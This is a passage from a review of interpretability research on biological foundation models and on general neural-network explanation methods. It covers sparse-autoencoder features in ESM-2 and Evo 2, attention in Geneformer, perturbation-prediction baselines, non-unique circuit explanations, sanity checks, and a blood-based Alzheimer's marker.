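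Most of these models train by predicting missing pieces of data. A protein language model receives a protein's sequence with some amino acids hidden and predicts the hidden ones. A genome model such as Evo 2 predicts each letter of a DNA sequence from those before it. Single-cell foundation models, such as Geneformer and scGPT, learn from tens of millions of individual cells. The data show how active each cell's genes are, and the model predicts some of this information from the rest.

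Predicting a gene's activity from other genes requires only co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active in the same cells. Regulation is a stronger relationship, in which changing one gene's activity changes another's. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C, A is active in half of all cells, and B and C each match A's state 90% of the time, independently of each other. B and C will then match each other in 82% of cells (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although neither affects the other. A model that must predict C without seeing A can therefore do well by copying B. But if a biologist switches off B, C will stay the same, and the model will wrongly predict that C switches off too. The link between A and B would also look the same in these data if B controlled A.

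### Features that match the parts of proteins

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked for known biology in a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. They trained sparse autoencoders on its six layers, converting the 320 units in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database. The labels included binding sites, motifs (short sequence patterns that recur in proteins with a shared function) and domains (larger sections with a characteristic structure or role).

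A feature often marks only a small part of a domain. One feature, for example, was active at just two positions in each domain of a family of DNA-cutting enzymes. It never marked anything else, but the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so it found only 1.1% of the labelled positions. Simon and Zou therefore counted positions when measuring false alarms and whole domains when measuring misses:

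- precision = marked positions that have the label / all marked positions
- recall = labelled domains with at least one correctly marked position / all labelled domains
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The enzyme feature's recall rose from 0.011 to 1, and its F1 score from about 0.02 to 1. A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. This threshold is fairly low, because a feature that touches every labelled domain can pass even if nearly two thirds of the positions it marks lie outside those domains.

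In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 of the network's own units. Much of that gap comes from having 32 times as many features as units, since 25% of the features matched a label and 14% of the units did. The features also covered more kinds of biology, matching 143 different labels compared with 15 for the units. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and repeated the analysis. Hundreds of features still tracked single types of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot label, so the matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

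A match between a feature and a label does not show exactly what the feature responds to. Three features matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family, while the other two responded to barrel shapes in many proteins. Swiss-Prot labels are also often inferred from a protein's resemblance to another that biologists have studied directly. A feature can match such a label by detecting the same resemblance, without containing any information about the chemistry of binding.

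Low scores can also mislead, because the databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which describes a later motif-finding method, notes that the main database of short motifs contained only about 350 in 2025. One of Simon and Zou's features marked a motif called the Nudix box in a protein that lacked the label in Swiss-Prot, and another database confirmed the motif. Such cases are better evidence than an ordinary match because the feature identified something missing from the original labels. Another feature suggested unlabelled binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but these sites still need to be tested in the laboratory.

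Swiss-Prot labels fitted fewer than a fifth of the features. For the rest, Simon and Zou tried having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions from examples. To check 1,200 descriptions, they had Claude use each one to predict the feature's activity in other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real activity. This is a useful test of a label, but Claude also received information about each protein, which might have helped it guess. Researchers who study narrower properties still name features by hand. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports hand-named features for small antibodies. Some corresponded to bonds known to stabilise the antibodies, and others to amino acids whose role nobody has tested.

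In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links (weighted connections between positions) join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports these figures but cautions that they do not prove the models rely on structure for their predictions.

Simon and Zou changed the activity of one kind of feature in ESM-2 to test whether the model uses it. In collagen and similar proteins, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features were active on this pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short sequence with a glycine near the start and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they increased the three features' activity at the visible glycine only, the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position rose. Features that responded to glycine in general changed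 the prediction only at the position where the researchers altered them. ESM-2 therefore uses the three features to continue the pattern. Simon and Zou chose this example because its effect is easy to measure, and they did not run a similar test on binding sites.

### Genome annotations in Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, can process a million letters of DNA at once. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the model, using genomes from both bacteria and more complex organisms. Goodfire chose that layer because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection, so the results cover only one promising layer.

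The researchers scored features against existing genome annotations with the same domain-based F1 as Simon and Zou. They found features for stretches of DNA that encode proteins, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding sections of a gene, and for genes whose RNA helps to build proteins. Other features tracked the helices and sheets of the folded protein, although Evo 2 had received only DNA, in which three letters specify one amino acid and the chain of amino acids then folds. But some amino acids are more common in helices than others, so a feature that detected a suitable mixture of three-letter codes would also partly match helices. Comparing the features with a simple predictor based on amino acid frequencies would show how much more information about structure they contain.

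*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages (viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's), independently tested Evo 2's published prophage feature on all its test genomes. In some genomes the feature was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After neighbouring signals were grouped, it scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680. The feature does detect prophages, but its accuracy varies between genomes, which a test on a few well-chosen ones would not have revealed.

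Interventions on Evo 2 are less advanced. Goodfire reports early signs that altering features can steer the model towards particular protein structures, but calls this considerably harder than steering a language model.

### Attention in Geneformer and scGPT

Biologists know only a fraction of the regulatory links between genes, so a single-cell model with a correct map of them would be very valuable. Some researchers have tried to read such a map from attention, treating strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea on Geneformer and scGPT in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

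The main test used data from Replogle and colleagues, who had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. For each of 280 such perturbations, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by the strength of Geneformer's attention link to the perturbed gene. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that really changed should come near the top. Kendiukhov compared this with a ranking by ordinary correlation in undisturbed cells, and with deprived baselines that ignored which gene had been perturbed. These used only each gene's average activity, how much it varied between cells, and how often the measurement failed to detect it. Kendiukhov later repeated the tests on RPE1, a line of retinal cells. The scores are AUROCs:

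| Basis for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three simple properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Effect of adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Some genes respond to almost any disturbance, so a list of those genes scores well whichever gene the biologist switches off. To remove this advantage, Kendiukhov matched each gene that responded in K562 cells with five similar genes that did not. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609, and adding attention to the simple properties still did not improve prediction.

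The title's claim that attention captures co-expression is less secure. Attention and correlation tied in K562, but two rankings can score equally and still contain different genes. Attention did better than correlation in RPE1, and worse (0.55 against 0.65) in an experiment that increased gene activity instead of reducing it. Kendiukhov thinks attention did better in RPE1 because it reflects the simple properties more closely. In both cell lines, attention didn't help once those properties were known.

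Kendiukhov also compared attention with TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets. Attention in layer 15 of 18 separated known pairs from others with an AUROC of 0.75, while the earliest layer was better at identifying proteins that bind each other. In one analysis, 76% of the advantage over guessing disappeared after Kendiukhov corrected for the genes' average activity and similar properties. In another, 97% of the match with TRRUST remained after such a correction, so the result seems to depend on the data or the method.

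Finally, Kendiukhov switched off the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched TRRUST. The K562 score barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads have no causal role in predicting perturbations. But the score measures how well attention links predict the changed genes, and the starting value of 0.704 is the one reported for layer 13. If Kendiukhov took the links from that layer, switching off later layers could not have affected them. That might explain why removing the heads that match TRRUST, which are mostly in late layers, did less than removing random ones. It would also explain why switching off all of layer 14 gave exactly 0.704.

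Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a positive control, meaning a case in which the same tests recover regulation known to be present. The study also examined mainly attention. Geneformer could hold information about regulation elsewhere and predict well without any readable map, so its predictions need to be tested separately.

### Simple baselines for gene perturbations

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested the predictions of seven deep-learning models. Five were single-cell foundation models, including scGPT and Geneformer. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were smaller networks designed to predict the effects of perturbations.

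The first task was to predict what happens when two genes become more active at once. Norman and colleagues had done this in K562 cells for 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested them on the other half, repeating this with five random divisions. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

*ŷ* = *y*ₐ + *y*ᵦ − *y*₀

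Here *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are the measured activities after changing each gene alone, and *y*₀ is the activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If another gene's activity is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after the first change and 2.5 after the second, the baseline predicts 3.5 after both. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline on the 1,000 most active genes.

Deep models should be most useful for predicting interactions, in which the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects, because addition can't predict these. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. No model identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change. That baseline can find some interactions because, when two strong effects partly cancel out or overlap, the result is closer to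 no change than the sum is. The deep models also mostly predicted interactions in which the joint effect was weaker than the sum. They rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the perturbation data used for training. The researchers used three datasets, two of them from Replogle and colleagues. One baseline always predicted the average result of the training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

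*Y* ≈ *G W P*ᵀ + *b*

*G* describes each measured gene by ten numbers, *P* does the same for each perturbed gene, *W* is a table of weights that links them, and *b* is the average result. None of the deep models that could be tested on this task consistently beat either baseline. For most genes, scGPT's predictions did not vary with which gene was perturbed.

The researchers then replaced *G* in the linear model with the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned. This version beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model with its own descriptions. Only a linear model whose *P* came from perturbations in another cell line won consistently. Data from real interventions helped more than data from millions of undisturbed cells, as one would expect if undisturbed cells mainly show co-expression.

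Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that careless use of the models explains the results. They concede that they used only four datasets and did not remove perturbations that might have failed in the laboratory. Other groups have reached similar results, including Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025).

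### A dispute over how to score the predictions

Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that poorly calibrated metrics make these models look no better than uninformative baselines. Suppose a perturbation raises 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit, and measurement noise adds an average squared error of 0.04 per gene. A perfect prediction has a total squared error of about 40, and a prediction of no change has about 50. A model that gets all ten genes right but is off by 0.11 on each of the others has about 52, which is worse than predicting no change.

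Miller and colleagues tested 13 scores on 14 datasets for how well each separated good predictions from uninformative ones. Common scores such as average squared error often did this poorly. On scores that gave more weight to the affected genes, or that compared rankings, the deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear baseline, and sometimes even addition. *Diversity by Design* (2025) adds that unweighted error harms training, because models trained on it tend to predict much the same response to every perturbation.

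Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, discuss this reply and accept that noise can dominate a score over all genes. But scoring only the most affected genes leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same. In the example, a model that predicted a one-unit rise in all 1,000 genes would score perfectly on the ten that rose. Their original paper had also scored predictions on the most affected genes, and addition still scored best.

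Another criticism implies that the usual scores overstate how well the models perform. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) found that different perturbations often have similar effects. In the RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in the phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of untreated cells, because many perturbations damage the chromosomes and these cells respond by ceasing to divide. A model can therefore score well by predicting a general stress response, which is a shortcut if the claim is that it has learned what each gene does. On a standard correlation score, predicting the average of all perturbed cells beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT in all ten datasets. When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the effects specific to each perturbation, unseen perturbations were much harder to predict, though some models partly recovered the effects of genes with related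 functions.

### Larger datasets and newer models

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, argue that the earlier datasets were too small. They work at GenBio AI, which developed some of the models they tested. They too found little benefit from foundation models on the data from Norman and colleagues. They then compared more than 600 models on about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. Most of the models took a description of each gene from a foundation model or database, and predicted a perturbation's effect from the known effects of perturbing similar genes.

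The source of the description mattered most. The ten best descriptions all came from existing biological knowledge, such as networks of known interactions between proteins or written summaries of what genes do. In K562, the best one closed 77% of the gap between always predicting the average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Descriptions from scGPT helped less, and those from Geneformer did worse than predicting the average. Combining all the sources reached the experimental limit in two of the four cell lines. For drugs, the combination did no better than chance.

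This is strong evidence that models can predict the effects of unseen gene perturbations better than the average does, but weaker evidence that they learned regulation from cells, because biologists supplied the most useful information. Some of that information may come from earlier publications of the same perturbation data, which would be leakage. Using only knowledge recorded before the experiments would test for this.

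The Arc Institute's model STATE, released in 2025, has done better than its predecessors. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (2026), used the predictions of four models to reconstruct which genes regulate which. GEARS, CPA and Geneformer did not significantly beat a linear model that had seen only untreated cells. STATE clearly did, but its F1 score of 0.462 means that many regulatory links were still missing or wrong. The Arc Institute's *Stack* introduces a newer model that can take on new tasks without retraining, and reports that this model beat the alternatives at predicting the effects of perturbations.

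Evidence on whether STATE and similar models beat simpler methods is mixed. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that COMPASS, a linear method, outperformed STATE, scGPT and GEARS at predicting known perturbations in new cell lines. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) combined scGPT with STATE's design and trained the result on simulated cells, whose true regulation is known. The combined model's predictions identified the perturbation with an accuracy of 0.962, but their average error over all genes was larger than the perturbed-mean baseline's. Whether the model beats that baseline therefore depends on whether a biologist wants to tell perturbations apart or to know every gene's activity. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open and recommends choosing scores to suit the intended use.

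### Why the protein and cell results differ

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) contrasts the successes with protein models and the failures with single-cell models. These results are compatible because they come from different tests. Simon and Zou tested whether a protein model contains patterns that biologists have already labelled, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested whether cell models predict the outcome of new experiments.

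The training data probably matter too. Evolution has removed many mutations that would have broken a binding site, so the surviving sequences carry information about which changes a protein tolerates. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store these evolutionary patterns rather than the physics of folding. An atlas of undisturbed cells contains much less information about what happens when a gene changes.

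Geneformer would also have looked successful by the first kind of test, since its attention matched known regulatory pairs with an AUROC of 0.75. Its weakness became clear only when Kendiukhov compared it with simple properties of single genes. An equivalent check for the protein features would measure how many Swiss-Prot labels a conventional search for conserved sequence patterns can recover, and whether the features add anything.

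## How many explanations can fit one network

Several explanations of how a network reaches its answers can fit the same network and pass the usual tests, much as several mechanisms of nature can fit the same data. This can happen even though researchers can read and change every number inside a protein or cell model, a level of access no biologist has to a living cell.

### Thousands of explanations for six hidden units

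Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose a network small enough for an exhaustive search. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including:

- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
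- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

Both formulas always give the right answer, but they use different intermediate values. For example, when *a* and *b* are both 1, "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" are true, while "*a* and not *b*" and "*b* and not *a*" are false.

Some researchers explain a network by first looking for a circuit, a set of units and connections that still gives the network's answers when they remove everything else. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the steps before it. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

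Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that hold its intermediate values. They test a match with an interchange intervention, which copies activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose a unit in a network that computes XOR seems to hold the value of "*a* or *b*". The researcher runs the network with both inputs at 0, but gives that unit the activity it had when only *a* was 1. If the match is right, "*a* or *b*" is now true and "*a* and *b*" is still false, so the output should change from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly. The researchers found 159 ways to locate these algorithms in the network.

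The totals probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, and a circuit that works alone may not be one the full network uses. But the two algorithms are different accounts of the computation, and the interventions did not rule out either.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

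*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a large network can have several circuits that barely overlap but produce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with a network's size, and forty components already have about a trillion subsets. With so many possible circuits, many inevitably give nearly the same output.

Experiments on language models have found the same problem, though not in every case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less so when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that differently worded prompts for the same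 task lead to different circuits.

Explanations may disagree less when they describe a network in more general terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though the components that carried it out changed.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But the choice matters to a scientist who hopes to learn about nature from the network, because each explanation may lead to a different hypothesis.

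An explanation of one network may also not apply to another equally accurate network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 networks that all tracked perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Matching an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing

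In a larger network, an intermediate value may be spread over many units, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity as a new list of numbers, some of which represent the value. They copy those numbers from one run into another, then convert the list back into the layer's activity. Most maps are linear, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

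In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, a map can perfectly match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then produce the match itself: it identifies the inputs from the activity, computes the algorithm's answer after the swap, and sets the activity so that the network gives that answer.

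The researchers showed that trained maps can do this in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a flexible map, the interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

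Restricting the map to linear functions makes such a result harder to get. In a Pythia model with 410 million adjustable numbers, the linear map's success rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and this trade-off is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues say that the linear map's more sensible-looking results don't formally justify choosing it.

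Allowing only linear maps may miss little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stored such an intermediate value non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can still produce false matches, by combining causally unrelated features to imitate the value that the researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

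Testing the map on unfamiliar examples is a more direct check. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences whose names had not appeared in its training. The map did badly, so its earlier success had depended on the particular names. This is like testing a drug model on unfamiliar molecules, except that the test applies to the explanation instead of the model.

Another check is to train the same probe or map on arbitrary labels, as Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes in 2019. If it does just as well, its original success may have come from its own capacity to memorise. Internò and colleagues could use this check to test their claim that a linear probe recovered the force from the orbit model.

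### Readable features from random weights

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first proposing an algorithm. They often judge its features by whether a language model's descriptions of them can predict when the features are active, as Simon and Zou did with Claude.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random noise every time the word appeared.

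A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "enzyme" even if the network has learned nothing. Such a feature is easy to describe. Features in the random copies tended to be active on only one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider range of words. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores don't show that autoencoders have found something a network has learned, not that autoencoders never do.

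In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For making targeted changes to a model's output, they scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72. In one version, however, a feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal.

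Their test on artificial data is more revealing because they knew the correct answer. They built the data from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If scientific models behave similarly, a biologist looking for signs of a rare protein family could easily miss them.

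The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the broader region of activity covered by a group of features can be reproducible even when the individual features are not.

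The protein features that Simon and Zou found are more convincing because none of the features from their shuffled copy of ESM-2 matched a Swiss-Prot label. Biologists had written those labels before anyone trained the autoencoder, whereas a language model writes its descriptions to fit the features it is given. A random network should therefore go through the same test as the trained one.

### Interventions that activate a hidden pathway

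Intervening on a feature does not always show whether a network uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, which then produces the output expected from changing the feature.

This can happen because interventions create patterns of activity that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose activity always lies within a circle of radius *r*. If one input gives (*r*, 0) and another gives (0, *r*), copying the first unit's activity from the first run into the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

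They also built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three units is above zero. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. They then shifted a class B input's earlier activity by the average difference between the classes, a common kind of intervention. The total rose from 0 to 0.5 and the network assigned the input to class A, as a researcher would expect, but all of the 0.5 came from the third unit, which no real input activates.

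Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models to test how easily researchers could be misled. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen then trained a linear map to find a direction in the models' activity that would switch the pronoun. With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the successful interventions on this task worked mainly through the pathways. The share was much lower for a grammar task in the smallest model, where the normal signal was strong.

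Checking whether the altered activity looked unusual did not help identify misleading successes. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway looked more normal than genuine ones by two standard measures. Liu and Chen had more success when they restricted each unit later in the network to the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This test identified misleading successes well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

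Planted pathways show that a search can find a misleading route, but they don't show how often such routes exist. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later units leaving their normal range. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions, it had few successes on the grammar task in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, but about 30% of them depended on later units leaving their normal range. Liu and Chen regard these only as suspected cases. The low figure for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept each unit within its range.

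The dispute is partly about what an intervention is for. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such an explanation can still be useful because it predicts and controls the output. By that standard, an intervention that reliably strengthens a forecast hurricane succeeds whatever pathway it uses. But it is weaker evidence about how the model normally forecasts hurricanes.

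Removing a component can also mislead researchers. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so an important component may appear unimportant. The opposite error occurs in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, which makes the silenced region seem more essential than it is.

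### What each control can establish

These analyses still have no agreed standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving and cite calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims. They propose a common framework for evaluating explanations and list the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

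Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should and should not change when someone alters it. For the XOR network, a researcher could change the units that a proposed circuit leaves out. If the output changed, the circuit would be incomplete. This test would probably rule out many of the 85 circuits. A prediction made before the experiment is also better evidence than an explanation fitted to its result.

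A known law can supply such predictions, as the Doppler law did in the radar study by Chen and colleagues. This works only where scientists know the law, but it lets them check whether a method gives correct answers before they use it where the law is unknown.

| If the analysis passes this control | It supports this claim | This could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The result disappears in a network with random weights | The result depends on training | The network may not use the information |
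| The probe or map does much worse on arbitrary labels, and works on unfamiliar inputs | The result is not just memorisation by the probe or map | The network may not use the information |
| The result recurs with different random starts and reasonable settings | It is not an accident of one analysis | Every run may share the same bias |
| An intervention has the predicted effect and keeps later activity normal | The network probably uses the information | An unnatural combination of normal values may have caused the effect |
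| The explanation predicts new interventions that its rivals get wrong | It is better than those rivals | Nobody may have thought of the right explanation |
| Separately trained networks give the same result | It is typical of networks trained this way | They may all have learned the same shortcut |
| The network follows a known law when researchers alter its inputs and activity | It computes something close to the law in the tested range | It may depart from the law elsewhere |

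Even an analysis that passed every control would provide evidence only about the network. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which scientists must test with independent evidence.

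## Discoveries read out of models: an Alzheimer's marker and two laboratory tests

Suppose a network diagnoses a disease from blood samples, and a researcher suspects that it relies on the length of the DNA fragments in them. Getting from that suspicion to a discovery takes several steps:

1. Check that the network uses fragment length, for example by altering the lengths and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.
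2. Restate the idea as a measurement that anyone can make without the network, such as the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters.
3. Test whether this measurement separates new patients from healthy people, and whether it does so better than existing measurements.
4. Look for other explanations, such as a difference in how clinics stored the blood.
5. If the claim is about a cause, change the supposed cause in a laboratory and see whether the effect follows.

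A claim about how a cell or a drug works needs the last step, but a diagnostic marker doesn't, because it only has to accompany the disease reliably.

### Nine features that follow fragment length

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool, and another 20 or so link it to the next. Enzymes cut the exposed links more easily than the wrapped DNA, so a typical fragment is about 167 letters long. Fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical tags whose pattern differs between cell types and so can indicate which type a fragment came from.

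Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for brain diseases, trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and their methyl tags. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Pleiades converts each DNA fragment from a person's blood into a list of numbers. A second network combines the fragments from each selected genome region, then combines the regions into one prediction per person. Prima Mente selected regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. The second network learned from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Although their blood yielded more than 30 billion fragments, the network had only 81 examples from which to learn who has the disease.

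In January 2026, Goodfire, which had earlier looked for biological features in Evo 2, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a joint analysis with Prima Mente of what this system relied on. Probes on Pleiades's last layer identified a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its place in the genome less well. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most.

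The probe result means little by itself, because a fragment's length is the number of letters the network receives and a probe might also read it from a network with random weights. The attribution is better evidence because it concerns the diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that length is what matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, that fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that tracks length may also carry information about methylation. Trimming letters from the ends of fragments without removing any methyl tags would help separate the two. Goodfire's customer page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, mentions that the team switched off the main signals to look for weaker ones behind them, but gives no results.

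The researchers also projected Pleiades's representations of fragments into three dimensions, where the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. Goodfire infers from how the curve bends near 147 and 167 letters that the model may devote extra capacity to these lengths. The U shape is unremarkable, because this kind of projection often produces an arch when data vary smoothly along one scale. According to the results section, the curve bends least around 167 letters, but the discussion lists 167 among the places where it bends most.

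### Eleven measures out of 2,478

The researchers next tested whether they could identify patients from fragment length, without using Pleiades. They calculated seven measures in each of 354 regions, or 2,478 per person, including the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome. They then ranked each person's regions on each measure, so the classifier received relative values instead of absolute ones.

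Choosing among so many candidate measures is risky with only 81 people. If none of the measures were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 measures that were picked at least 90 times. This procedure removes measures that depend on one or two unusual people. But every resample comes from the same group, so a measure that separates these patients by luck will do so in most resamples too. Detecting such measures requires testing them on new people.

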